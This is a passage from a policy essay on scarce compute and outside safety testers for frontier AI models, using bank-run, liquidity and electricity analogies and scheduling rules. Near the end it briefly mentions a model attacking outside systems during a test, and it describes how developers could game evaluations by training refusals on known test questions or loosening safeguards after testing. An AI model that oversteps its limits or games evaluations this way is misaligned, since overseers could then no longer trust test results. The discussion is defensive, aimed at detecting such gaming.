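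The case for leniency is that there are so few testers. Under a strict rule, one small team of biologists could decide which of three rival models comes out first, perhaps just by the order in which it handles requests. Developers would press the team to work faster, and the richest could book its time months ahead. A newcomer with a safer model might have to wait behind them. An updated model with stronger safeguards could also be delayed while the public kept using the old one.

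A strict rule may also be hard to maintain. The EU set a strict medical-device deadline, but lawmakers extended it when enforcing it threatened the supply of products to hospitals. If AI developers expect the same, they have less reason to prepare. An enforced rule with a narrow exception may lead to more testing than a strict rule that lawmakers suspend whenever it becomes inconvenient.

Regulators can also respond to a shortage by approving more testers quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that licensing would draw in new verifiers, including insurance specialists and former engineers from AI companies. This is plausible, because a legal requirement guarantees customers. But the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and many of the best-qualified people come from the companies they would assess.

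The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules. Officials would then face pressure to license someone, since the verification duty can't start until they do. If they accept weak applicants, developers could meet the requirement with superficial assessments, and the shortage would seem to be over. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits, which may attract applicants who fear being sued after a disaster but would remove one penalty for careless work.

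The main remaining penalty for a verifier would be losing its licence, which officials must revoke in several cases, including when the verifier's methods become obsolete. But with only three verifiers, revoking one licence could send a third of the developers to the other two at once. Officials may hesitate for that reason, so a shortage can lower standards long after the first licences are issued.

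## How far does the comparison with a liquidity shortage hold?

A developer that has leased plenty of compute for next year but can't get chips this week is like a bank that owns good loans but can't pay its depositors today. Both lack liquidity, which is the ability to get cash, or in this case usable compute, when they need it. Economists have worked out how such shortages arise in banking and what can stop them. Their classic papers are not about AI, so the applications to compute and testing here are analogies, not published findings.

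### How a sound bank runs out of cash

A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time but lends much of their money out for years. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* explains that such a bank can be solvent, with assets worth more than its debts, but unable to turn those assets into cash quickly without large losses. The standard model of this problem comes from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) works through the model with numbers.

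In his example, 100 people have $1 each. They can buy an investment that pays $2 if they hold it for two periods but $1 if they sell after the first. A quarter of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. A bank takes everyone's dollar, buys the investment, and offers each depositor a choice of $1.28 early or about $1.81 late. This pays slightly less on average than investing alone ($1.68 instead of $1.75), but cautious people prefer it because they get more if they need the money early.

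If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank sells 32 of its 100 units of investment to pay them. The other 68 units grow to $136, or $1.81 for each of the 75 people who wait. They have no reason to withdraw early, so the bank survives.

But all 100 depositors have the right to withdraw $1.28 early, and the bank can raise only $100 by selling everything. After 78 withdrawals, it would have 16 cents' worth of investments left, which would grow to 32 cents for the remaining 22 people to share. A 79th withdrawal would bring the total to $101.12, more than the bank has. A depositor who expects more than 56.25 percent of depositors to withdraw early should therefore do the same, even without needing the cash, because waiting would pay less than $1.28.

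Both outcomes are stable. If people expect 27 percent to withdraw, those who can wait will wait, and if they expect 97 percent, everyone tries to withdraw. Moving from one outcome to the other takes an event that nearly everyone sees, such as a newspaper story that the bank is in trouble. Even people who know the story is false may withdraw, because they think others will believe it.

Diamond describes two ways to stop a run. The bank can announce that it will pay only the first 25 people early. The other depositors then know they can collect $1.81 later, so they don't panic and the bank never has to refuse anyone. This works less well if the number of people who really need their money early varies, because the bank will sometimes turn some of them away. The other way is deposit insurance, which promises to pay everyone in full. If everyone withdraws anyway, a government can raise the money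 through taxes.

### Hoarding compute

Suppose ten developers share a pool of 100 units of compute, and each needs 10. If they all expect capacity to be available whenever they ask, each claims 10, and the pool is just large enough. If they expect a shortage, each may claim 15 to keep some in reserve. If the provider fills these claims in order, the first six developers get 15 each, the seventh gets 10, and the last three get nothing. The first six leave 30 units idle, enough to supply the last three, so the shortage results from the developers' expectation of one.

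The provider could instead cut all the claims by the same proportion. Each developer would then get 10, but a developer that asked for 10 while the others asked for 15 would get only 6.9. Next time it will ask for more too, and the provider will learn less and less from the claims about what anyone needs.

This pool is more fragile than Diamond's bank, because a single developer that claims 15 units leaves another short. A pool of 120 units could withstand four such developers. A bank in a run sells investments for half of what they would later be worth, whereas developers that hoard compute waste hours that someone else could have used. The closest equivalent to an early sale is probably an interrupted training run, which loses the work done since its last save.

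Both of Diamond's remedies have a rough equivalent. If the provider guaranteed each developer 10 units and refused to give anyone more, nobody would have a reason to claim 15. As with the bank, this fails when needs vary. A developer that needs 14 units for an urgent retest would get only 10, even if another was using 6. The equivalent of deposit insurance would be a guarantee that developers who give up idle chips can recall them within, say, a day, which would make them more willing to give chips up. The guarantor would need enough capacity to return the chips even if many developers recalled them at once.

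It is hard to tell how much of this happened in 2026. Anjney Midha, a technology investor, says the richest companies are "hoarding" infrastructure, according to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026). His company, Amp, estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the computing power inside independent AI labs is idle, as the newsletter Sources reports in *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. Amp buys compute and shares it among startups and universities, so it benefits if people believe existing capacity is badly used.

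Idle chips are also weak evidence of a run, because large, long-term contracts can leave chips idle even if nobody fears a shortage. Midha himself says in Odd Lots' *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute* that small labs have to sign such contracts. The evidence would be stronger if developers leased more chips as rents rose but used a smaller share of them. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how much of its leased compute each developer uses.

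A run on testers could start with double bookings. Suppose an evaluator has ten slots in a quarter, and ten developers each expect to finish one model. Release dates often slip, so worried developers might each book two slots to be safe. If they all did, the first five would take all ten slots and use only five. The evaluator could offer the unused slots at short notice, but only to developers whose models were ready. This scenario is hypothetical, and testers' complaints in 2026 were mostly about late notice and poor access, which suggests that developers booked too late rather than too early.

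### What a pool can and can't cover

Diamond's example assumes that exactly a quarter of depositors need money early. *Private and Public Supply of Liquidity* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1996; journal version 1998) examines what happens when firms need extra cash partway through a project and the total need is uncertain.

In one of their examples, each firm puts in 9 of its own money, investors add 1, and the firm starts a project of size 10. Later, it needs extra cash to finish, and any amount from 0 to 20 is equally likely. Finishing is worth 30, so it is always worthwhile. But the firm can raise at most 11 from outsiders, because its owner must keep a large enough stake to have a reason to work hard. A firm that needs 20 is therefore 9 short and has to abandon a good project.

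If there are many firms and their needs are independent, the group has enough money, because the average need is 10 and each firm can raise 11. The difficulty is getting the money to the firms that need it. If each firm prepares by buying shares in all the others, those shares are worth only 1 when it needs cash, so it still falls 8 short in the worst case. Lucky firms hold shares they don't need, but they won't rescue an unlucky firm because they would lose money.

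An intermediary such as a bank can solve this by promising every firm a credit line of 20. At the start, it collects a fee from each firm or takes a stake in it, to cover its losses on the firms that draw heavily. It has to make the promise in advance because no lender would later choose to take those losses.

If all firms need 20 at the same time, no intermediary can help, because each firm is 9 short and none has any to spare. Holmstrom and Tirole conclude that the extra liquidity must come from outside. In their model, the government sells bonds to the firms in advance, and the firms cash them in when the shock comes. The government can pay because it can tax consumers, who could not credibly promise the money themselves. Ideally, the bonds would pay more when the shock is large, so that firms don't tie up money in protection they won't need.

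The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose ten developers hold 10 units each. If one needs 19 units for an urgent job and the others need 9 each, the total is 100, and a pool can meet every need. If rival launches push all ten to 19, they need 190 units, and sharing 100 can't cover that. The extra capacity would have to come from users whose demand doesn't rise with AI launches, such as scientists who use government or university supercomputers.

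Amp is an early test of the first half of this argument. The Star reports that its partners include Periodic Labs, which works on scientific discovery, and Eleven Labs, which generates voices. Pooling depends on members being busy at different times, and these two may be. But Amp buys its compute from data-centre operators, so it would probably struggle to find more when the whole market sold out. The head of Periodic Labs told The New York Times, where The Star's article first appeared, that the main benefit is bargaining power. That may get members a larger share of the available chips, but only by leaving fewer for other customers.

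A common shock in testing would require people who don't normally test frontier models, such as penetration testers from banks or virologists from public laboratories. They would need security checks and some training before the surge, much as the firms in Holmstrom and Tirole's model have to buy bonds before the shock.

### Why members may hold too little themselves

A pool also changes how much each member keeps for itself. Bhattacharya and Gale (1987), in *Preference shocks, liquidity, and central bank policy*, studied banks that can lend to each other. According to the summary of their result in *Uncertain liquidity and interbank contracting* (Bhattacharya and Fulghieri, 1994), a bank with free access to a lending market holds too few cash-like assets, because these earn less than long-term loans and the bank counts on borrowing from others.

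Bhattacharya and Fulghieri analyse a related case, in which some banks' short-term investments pay out late. Ideally, banks that were paid on time would lend to the others at zero interest. But suppose long-term investments earn 10 percent. A bank could put all its money into them, claim that its short-term investments were late, and borrow for free. If banks can't see each other's holdings, they are all tempted to do this, and if they all did, none would have cash to lend.

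The best workable contract in the model therefore has smaller loans and an interest rate above the return on long-term investments. This gives banks a reason to hold cash, because they can profit from lending it, but unlucky banks get only partial protection. These two effects pull in opposite directions, so banks may hold either more or less cash than in the ideal arrangement.

A compute pool that lends at cost could create the same problem. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour per chip, a developer pays about $39,500 to keep 100 H100s idle for a week. If it can borrow chips from other members at the same hourly rate whenever it needs them, it has little reason to pay for idle ones. If all ten members think this way, the pool has no spare chips to lend.

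Markets don't inevitably undersupply liquidity, however. *How Should Bank Liquidity Be Regulated* (2017) starts from a model in which markets supply the right amount without intervention, then examines which of its assumptions fail in practice. For compute, one assumption that likely fails is that prices rise when chips are scarce. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, found that providers on one large marketplace typically charged half the standard price for work that could wait, whether their chips were busy or idle. A company that can't charge more during a shortage earns less from keeping spare capacity.

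Amp avoids part of the problem by buying the capacity itself instead of relying on members' spare chips. According to Sources, it gives its portfolio companies compute at cost and resells the excess at a modest profit. If Amp can't resell the excess, it and its investors pay for the idle chips.

Developers can rely on each other's spending on testers in a similar way. If one developer pays an evaluator to keep a biologist free, its rivals may benefit when it doesn't need her, so each would prefer that another company paid. Bhattacharya and Gale suggest that a central bank could require banks to hold reserves, at least of the assets it can observe. An equivalent rule for testing could set a minimum number of paid tester-weeks, but it would be harder to check whether those testers could test a particular model.

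### Bagehot's rule

In 1873, the British journalist Walter Bagehot published the best-known advice for central banks in a panic, usually summed up as lending freely, at a high rate, against good security. Lending freely reassures depositors that the cash won't run out. The high rate discourages banks that don't need a loan from borrowing. Good security, meaning assets the central bank can keep if the borrower doesn't repay, helps separate banks that are temporarily short of cash from those that have lost too much money to survive.

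Central banks still act as lenders of last resort, but their loans don't always save a bank. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after the largest single-day bank run in US history, and two other large banks failed soon after. All three had sought emergency cash from the Federal Reserve (Scott and Kortje, *Lender of Last Resort*, 2025).

In a compute version, an operator might keep some chips free or be able to reclaim them quickly. A developer that needs 10,000 chip-hours in its launch week would pay 50 percent more than the usual rent and pledge 10,000 chip-hours from its own lease next month. If the usual rent is $2.35 per chip-hour, the surcharge comes to about $11,750. A developer with an urgent need would gladly pay this, but the surcharge would make hoarding more expensive.

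The pledge is a good test of whether the need is temporary, because a developer facing only a surge will have spare hours next month to repay the loan. If the shortage lasts, the developer won't have those hours, and the operator will run out of chips to lend. A lasting shortage is therefore the closest equivalent to a bank being insolvent rather than just short of cash. A developer would also have to arrange such loans in advance, because it can't move an unreleased model to someone else's chips until it has checked the security there.

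Bagehot's rule is less suitable for testing, because a high price would favour the richest developers and discourage tests that mainly protect other people. It might be better to ask for time instead of money, for example by requiring a developer that wants an urgent slot to accept a longer testing window. The closest equivalent to good collateral would be proof that the model, its documentation and the evaluator's access are ready, so that the slot isn't wasted.

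Economists disagree about the high rate, even for banks. In Bhattacharya and Gale's model, the central bank insures banks against bad luck, which is an argument for subsidised lending. A subsidy would make sense as insurance for a developer hit by an unexpected retest, but it would reward poor planning if the developer had chosen to launch in the same week as its rivals.

### Where compute and testing differ from cash

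In the models of Diamond and of Holmstrom and Tirole, the government helps by taking real resources from people who have some to spare, not by printing money. This weakens the most obvious objection to the comparison, which is that a central bank can create money within minutes but nobody can create chips or experienced evaluators that quickly. As an example of limited supply, The Decoder reported that the head of the cloud company Vultr said in spring 2026 that customers had already claimed all the power available through the end of the year.

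For compute, somebody would have to play the same role by moving chips from less urgent work. A cloud company could pause its own research, and a government could use its own supercomputers or perhaps order companies to give priority to certain jobs. Such transfers could take hours or days instead of years. They would burden the people whose work stopped, just as the taxes in the model burden taxpayers.

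The Decoder's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI startups to loosen Big Tech's grip* compares Nvidia to a central bank because it promises some young cloud companies that it will lease back their GPUs if they can't find customers. This protects those companies against a glut. It may also lead them to buy more chips, which could help users later, but it doesn't guarantee users any capacity in a shortage.

Cash can also be saved for later use, unlike chip-hours and tester-hours. Aethir's *Beyond the Chip*, a blog post from a company that sells cloud computing, calls for a strategic compute reserve modelled on the US oil reserve. Oil left in storage for a year can still be used, but a reserve chip left idle for a year loses that year of work and becomes more outdated. A compute reserve is therefore more like a power station on standby than an oil reserve.

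Compute is also less uniform than money, so borrowed compute is harder to return in kind. Some companies are trying to standardize it. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a unit equal to one H100 running for an hour at a standard level of numerical precision, with fixed conversion factors for other chips. In May 2026, the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced futures contracts that use this unit. But the number of units doesn't show whether the chips form one cluster.

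Futures also protect buyers mainly against high prices. A rival plan from Nodal Exchange would settle its contracts in cash, so a developer that had bought them would receive money when chip rents rose but would still have to find the chips. If every provider had sold out, the payment would make up for some of the loss, but the developer couldn't run its model.

Testers' time is even harder to lend. OpenAI can't borrow a week of a virologist's time from Anthropic and return it later. Two developers could swap slots at the same evaluator, which is close to repayment in kind, but only if the evaluator could get access to both models and had the right specialists free on the new dates.

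Finally, reassurance can end a pure bank run, because depositors who regain confidence no longer want their cash early. When five launches in the same week cause a surge in demand for compute, reassurance may stop developers from claiming 15 units when they need 10, but it can't end the surge, because developers who need 19 units will still need them.

Economists also dispute how often bank runs are pure panics. An article from the Cato Institute argues that Diamond and Dybvig's model is based more on myths about US banking than on its history. It cites evidence that people withdrew money in 1933 to get gold, because they expected the incoming president, Franklin D. Roosevelt, to devalue the dollar. Companies that stockpiled chips in 2026 may also have had good reasons, since chip rents did rise.

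### The comparison with electricity

Published comparisons between AI and other markets often use electricity. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, calls electricity the closest analogue to AI tokens because suppliers can't store either, can't add much capacity quickly, and face demand that varies over time. Zhu also uses electricity economics to analyse how providers could price spare compute. Amp wants to do for compute what PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, does for power, according to Sources.

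On a power grid, output must match demand at every moment. Batteries and reservoirs can store some energy, but the operator mostly relies on power stations that can start or increase output quickly. If these aren't enough, it pays some customers to use less. As a last resort, it cuts power to one area after another to prevent an uncontrolled failure of the whole grid, usually trying to spare hospitals and other essential services.

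| | Cash | Electricity | Compute | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep if unused? | Yes | Only in limited storage | No | No |
| Where can extra supply come from at once? | A central bank | Standby power stations | Idle chips or interrupted jobs | Idle testers or postponed tests |
| Is one unit as good as another? | Yes | Nearly | Partly | Rarely |
| Can demand wait? | Usually not in a panic | Some of it | Research and batch jobs can | Until the release decision |
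| What happens in a severe shortage? | Emergency loans or bank failures | Planned cuts | Queues, caps and refusals | Shorter or missing tests |

Compute is more like electricity than cash in how it can be stored and when demand occurs. On one public marketplace that Zhu cites, AI use was 2.6 times as high in the busiest hour of the day as in the quietest. Providers need enough chips for the busy hours, so many chips are little used at night, like power stations that run only at peak times.

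Planned cuts also have an equivalent in AI compute. Customers who rent chips under spot contracts have agreed to lose them first, like factories that get cheaper power in return for accepting interruptions. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* describes a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in which software from Emerald AI cut power use by jobs on 256 GPUs by 25 percent for three hours while maintaining service quality. The trial was small, and NVIDIA has an interest in showing that data centres can be flexible, but the result suggests that an operator can slow AI work in an orderly way when it knows which jobs can wait.

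AI companies have some advantages over power companies in a shortage. If requests exceed capacity for a minute, the queue gets longer, but this doesn't threaten every other data centre. Providers can also raise total output at the expense of speed. Zhu explains that a chip can process many requests together, though each user then waits longer for every word. Grid operators can lower the voltage slightly to similar effect, but they have much less room to do so.

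Sharing compute is harder than sharing power in other respects. Power lines connect generators to customers across a region, while a developer can't use a rival's chips without a contract and secure access. Even within one company, loading a model onto different chips takes seconds to minutes. A grid operator can also order cuts across its region. Amp can only divide the capacity it has bought, and no one has the authority to decide which AI jobs stop first across the industry.

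The price increases have differed too. Xing cites research showing that wholesale electricity prices can briefly exceed 100 times their normal level. Chip rents rose far less in 2026, and providers rationed many users' access through caps and queues instead of through higher prices.

Outside testing fits either comparison less well, because testers can work only on models that match their skills, clearance and access. Overloaded evaluators can spend less time on each model, much as a grid operator might lower the voltage. The operator can measure the voltage drop, but an evaluator that cuts a three-week test to four days may not know which problems it would have found in the full three weeks.

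## Who should be served first?

An evaluator with two free teams and five requests needs a rule for choosing which requests to serve first, and so does a cloud company with 1,000 free chips and orders for 3,000. Even with capacity fixed, the rule can change which dangerous models get tested in time. A good rule is quick to apply, is fair to small developers, puts the most important work first, and gives nobody a reason to lie.

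### Queues, lotteries and interruptions

First come, first served gives an available team or chip to whoever asked first. This takes almost no time or judgement, but it rewards early booking more than need. A large developer can employ someone to book testers months ahead, before anyone knows when the model will be ready. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting requests only when the model is ready for testing. But developers that launch in the same week would then join the queue within hours of each other, and that small difference could determine which model goes untested.

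A lottery removes the advantage of submitting a request early. The evaluator collects requests until a set time, gives each one a random number, and serves them in order of those numbers. Developers can improve their odds by entering more than once. If four rivals have one entry each, a developer that enters four versions of the same model has a 50 percent chance of getting the first slot, compared with 20 percent if it enters once. Limiting each developer to one entry mostly solves this problem, but a lottery still doesn't take risk into account.

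Priority with preemption lets urgent work interrupt other work. Each job belongs to a priority class. When an urgent job arrives, the scheduler stops jobs in the lowest class until enough chips are free, and later restarts them from their last save. If a training run on 1,000 chips saves its progress every two hours, an interruption loses about one hour of work on average, which would cost $2,350 at the March 2026 rent for H100s. Testers are harder to interrupt, because a biologist who stops halfway may lose access to the model before she can return.

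Users can game this rule by calling every request urgent. An operator can discourage this by giving each user only a few urgent requests per year, so that anyone who uses one on routine work has fewer left for an emergency.

### Equal shares

Operators that want to share compute equally often use max-min fairness. The scheduler raises everyone's share together until someone has all they asked for, then divides the rest among the others. If one of three users wants only 20 percent of a cluster, the other two get 40 percent each. In a weighted version, a user with a weight of 2 gets twice as much as one with a weight of 1.

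Max-min fairness removes one reason to hoard. In the earlier example of ten developers sharing 100 units, cutting all claims by the same proportion left the one honest developer with less than the 10 units it needed. Under max-min fairness, that developer gets its full 10, and the others gain nothing by asking for 15.

Most jobs need several resources at once, such as processors and memory. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one it takes up the largest fraction of. The scheduler always runs the next task from the user with the smallest share of its dominant resource.

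In the original example, a cluster has 9 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 11 percent of the CPUs and 22 percent of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is CPUs. The scheduler proceeds as follows:

1. A runs a task and has 22 percent of the memory.
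2. B runs a task and has 33 percent of the CPUs.
3. A has the smaller share, so it runs a second task and reaches 44 percent.
4. B now has the smaller share, so it runs a second task and reaches 67 percent.
5. A runs a third task and also reaches 67 percent.

All nine CPUs are now busy, so the scheduler stops with A running three tasks and B running two. If the users had split the cluster in half, A could have run only two whole tasks and B only one.

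*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) describes four attractive properties of dominant resource fairness. Every user does at least as well as with an equal split, nobody would prefer another user's allocation, nobody gains by lying about their needs, and no other allocation would help one user without hurting another. The proofs assume that each user needs resources in fixed proportions and that the scheduler can divide those resources finely.

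Resistance to lying is the property other rules tend to lack. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they kept them busy enough, for example 80 percent of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target. Users can also manipulate a system that gives everyone an equal share of each resource and lets them trade. In the CPU example, B would end up with 55 percent of the CPUs after trading if it were honest, but 60 percent if it claimed that its tasks needed 2 GB instead of 1.

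But dominant resource fairness can waste a lot of capacity. Suppose nine users need mostly chips and a tenth needs mostly memory, but all of them need at least a little of both. The scheduler stops when the chips run out, with every user holding about one ninth of its dominant resource. Almost eight ninths of the memory sits idle, even though a few more chips would let the tenth user use nearly all of it.

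Lou and Luo designed a rule for two resources that comes much closer to the best fair allocation, within about 10 percent with ten users. They proved that no such improvement is possible in the worst case when there are three or more resources. With three, any rule that guarantees everyone at least an equal split and never rewards lying can produce as little as a third of the value of the best fair allocation.

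Clusters that mix old and new chips have a similar problem. *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2024) gives an example in which a user raises its share of the faster chips from 25 to 33 percent by exaggerating how much they speed up its work.

Equal shares at every moment can also be unequal over time. Suppose two developers share 10 units a week. In the first week, only the first developer needs any, and it takes all 10. If both need 10 in the second week and get 5 each, the first ends up with 15 in total and the second with 5. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) studies a rule that counts past use, which would give the second developer all 10 units in the second week.

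Counting past use gives users a reason to lie, because a user that takes less than it needs today has a stronger claim tomorrow. But Fikioris and colleagues prove that, with one resource, lying can raise a user's total by at most 50 percent. The user would also have to know everyone's future demand to be sure of gaining anything. For users whose demand surges at different times, fairer totals seem worth this risk.

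### Ranking by cost of delay

Equal shares don't account for how much each user loses by waiting. Smith's rule, also called the cμ rule, divides the loss from each week of delay to a job by the job's duration in weeks, and the job with the highest result goes first.

Suppose each week of waiting for test A's result does 10 units of harm, and each week of waiting for test B's does 4. A takes five weeks to run and B takes one. Dividing weekly harm by running time gives 2 for A and 4 for B, so B goes first even though A is more urgent. B then finishes after one week and A after six, for a total harm of 4 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 64. If A goes first, the total is 10 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 74. Running B first does less harm because A waits only one extra week, rather than B waiting five.

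*Elements of Scheduling* (2020) gives the proof that no other order has a lower total cost of delay when one machine, or one testing team, has all its jobs waiting at the start. Interrupting jobs doesn't help in that case. If every job has the same cost of delay, the rule puts the shortest jobs first.

Long tests can wait indefinitely under this rule. If a new test like B arrived every week, A would never start. One solution is to raise a test's cost of delay the longer it waits. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) explains that a generalised version of the rule, which uses each job's current cost, is close to optimal when the system is very busy and costs grow in this way. If A's cost rose by 2 each week it waited, its ratio would pass B's after five weeks.

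The rule also needs estimates of how long each job will take. Ayalon and Cohen (2026) show in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* that if a job can take up to α times as long as expected, the total delay on one machine, weighted by how much delay matters for each job, is at most √α times the lowest possible. An evaluator whose tests sometimes take four times as long as planned would therefore have at most twice the lowest possible total, which is surprisingly little for such poor estimates.

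With a single team, the same limit applies to errors in the cost of delay. Swapping each job's cost of delay with its duration and reversing the order leaves the total unchanged, so the two kinds of error do equal damage. But an evaluator can estimate durations from its own past tests, whereas it usually has to ask the developer what a delay would cost, and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

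The order also depends on whose losses the evaluator counts. If a model can't be released until it passes a test, each week of delay reduces the developer's revenue and keeps users from benefiting from the model. If the developer releases the model without waiting, the main concern is the harm it might do before it is tested. An evaluator concerned with safety would then test a widely used model with weak safeguards before one that hasn't been released.

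### How public programmes allocate computing time

Governments already ration computing time for researchers through programmes that combine several of these rules. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers free access to computing. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. EuroHPC JU, an EU public body, shares out time on a network of supercomputers.

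| Route | Size of award | How applicants are chosen | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | Small trials | First come, first served | 2 working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | Rolling assessment | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU hours | Assessment after a cut-off date | Two cut-offs a month |
| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | The largest projects | Peer review | 6 months |
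| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU hours | Rolling assessment | No fixed deadline |
| UK Rapid Access (smaller companies) | Up to 20,000 GPU hours | Rolling assessment | No fixed deadline |
| UK AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | Peer review and partial lottery | At least 5 weeks from deadline to start |
| US NAIRR start-up | Up to 3 months on one system | Review | 2 weeks |
| US NAIRR research | 12-month projects | Review | Monthly |

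The European details come from EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* and its Playground and cut-off rules, LUMI (one of the supercomputers), and EUSPA (the EU's space agency, 2026). Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists the UK routes, and Granted AI, a commercial site for grant seekers, lists the American ones. An allocation of 50,000 GPU hours is enough to run 64 GPUs continuously for about a month.

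The UK uses the most unusual method for its large awards, which is to have applicants review each other's proposals. The *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU hours, enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. Each applicant reviewed up to five other proposals, and anyone who failed to do so was automatically rejected (*AI open access call*, 2026). The organisers divided applicants into pools so that nobody's scores could affect the ranking of their own proposal, which removed the reason to mark down a rival.

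Reviewers sorted proposals into three tiers. Those in the top tier had priority, and the organisers could use a partial lottery to allocate what remained among the middle-tier proposals. This way, the allocation doesn't rely on distinctions reviewers can't make, such as between the 20th-best proposal and the 21st.

Other UK awards use shares and staged access. Under the *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, UKRI, the UK's research funding agency, starts from equal access for all fellows to a total of 6 million GPU hours and lets others use what a fellow doesn't need. On another access route, UKRI treats the first month as a trial if the applicant hasn't used the system before, and holds back the full award until the project has proved feasible. Applicants therefore gain less by exaggerating what they can do.

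Demand seems to be far above supply, at least in the UK. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that in three months, start-ups submitted over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, which could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year running nonstop. The start-ups therefore asked for about 17 months of the entire machine, which they share with academic researchers.

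Sovereign AI, the government unit behind the offer, benefits from showing strong interest, and applicants who expect their requests to be cut may ask for more than they need. But even a quarter of the hours requested would fill the machine for four months. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the compute available to the start-ups it supports, and it offers each up to 1 million GPU hours.

The American figures count only successful applicants, so they don't show how many missed out. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, while Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts the total at about 900 teams and educators after two and a half years. In Europe, the winner of one competition gets up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year, which leaves less for everyone else.

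No route in the table is specifically for safety testing. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* mentions AI safety only as one example of basic research. The closest thing to an urgent track is a clause in the open access call that lets the government pause users' access to make room for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements".

Even a fast route to public compute would be of limited use for testing an unreleased model. A two-week review would have taken up most of the time SecureBio had to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and developers are unlikely to put an unreleased model on a public supercomputer. Public compute is better suited to building tests in advance and examining models that anyone can download.

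### Ranking outside tests by risk

An evaluator needs to consider risk in a way that most of these rules don't.

| Rule | Speed | Fairness | Safety | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Immediate | Favours developers that plan far ahead | Ignores risk | Book before the model is ready |
| Lottery | Fast | Equal chances | Ignores risk | Enter several versions |
| Equal or weighted shares | Fast | Equal time, whatever the need | Takes time from risky models for safe ones | Split one developer into two |
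| Priority with preemption | Very fast for urgent work | Burdens users whose work stops | Good if "urgent" means dangerous | Call everything urgent |
| Cost of delay | Needs estimates | Favours short tests | Depends on whose costs count | Exaggerate the cost |
| Auction | Fast | Favours rich developers | Follows profits | Buy a slot to delay a rival |
| Ranking by risk | Slow | Depends on the evaluator's judgement | Best if the estimates are good | Make the model look more or less risky |

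Ranking by risk is difficult because the evaluator has to estimate the risk before the test. Four signals could help, though developers can influence all of them.

The first consideration is how much more capable the model is than its predecessors. An evaluator could measure this with a light automated test, which takes AISI a few days. A developer that wants a low score could supply a weak early version or spread a large improvement over several small updates. Comparing each model with the last fully tested one, instead of the last release, would catch the small updates once they added up.

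How widely a developer plans to release a model matters because the same model can do more harm if more people can use it. Models that anyone can download should rank highest, since the developer can't take them back. A developer could announce a small trial and then open the model to everyone a week later, so the evaluator should treat a test result as valid only for the release the developer described.

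Evaluators can also do a rough check of safeguards quickly, as SecureBio's early findings on GPT-6.2 Astra showed. But a developer could train its model to refuse known test questions, or submit a cautious version for testing and loosen its safeguards before release. To guard against this, evaluators can keep some questions secret and repeat a few of them on the released model.

Past incidents, such as a model attacking outside systems during a test, show where a developer's controls have failed. But counting them makes a developer that reports its own incidents look worse than one that hides them, so an evaluator could give more weight to incidents that outsiders discovered.

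Whether a developer wants to look risky depends on the law. If a model must be tested before release, being tested first is worth money, so developers will exaggerate the danger. If testing is voluntary, a high rank in the queue may bring only unwelcome attention, so they will understate the danger.

Even with perfect estimates, evaluators shouldn't always test the riskiest model first. Suppose an evaluator has six weeks before three models are released. Testing the riskiest would take all six weeks and prevent $60 million of expected harm. Testing the other two would take three weeks each and prevent $40 million and $30 million, or $70 million in total. The evaluator should therefore rank tests by the expected harm they prevent per week. A model that other evaluators have already examined closely might rank low because another test would prevent less harm.

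Real estimates will be much rougher than this, so an evaluator could copy the UK's method by sorting models into three risk groups and drawing lots within each. Small exaggerations would then rarely change a model's group, although developers whose models are near a boundary would still have a reason to exaggerate.

### Reserved shares for different groups

A strict ranking can shut out whole groups. If large developers' models always look riskiest, small developers may never get their models tested. Doctors and officials faced a similar problem with ventilators and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2020), by Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez and colleagues, proposed a solution.

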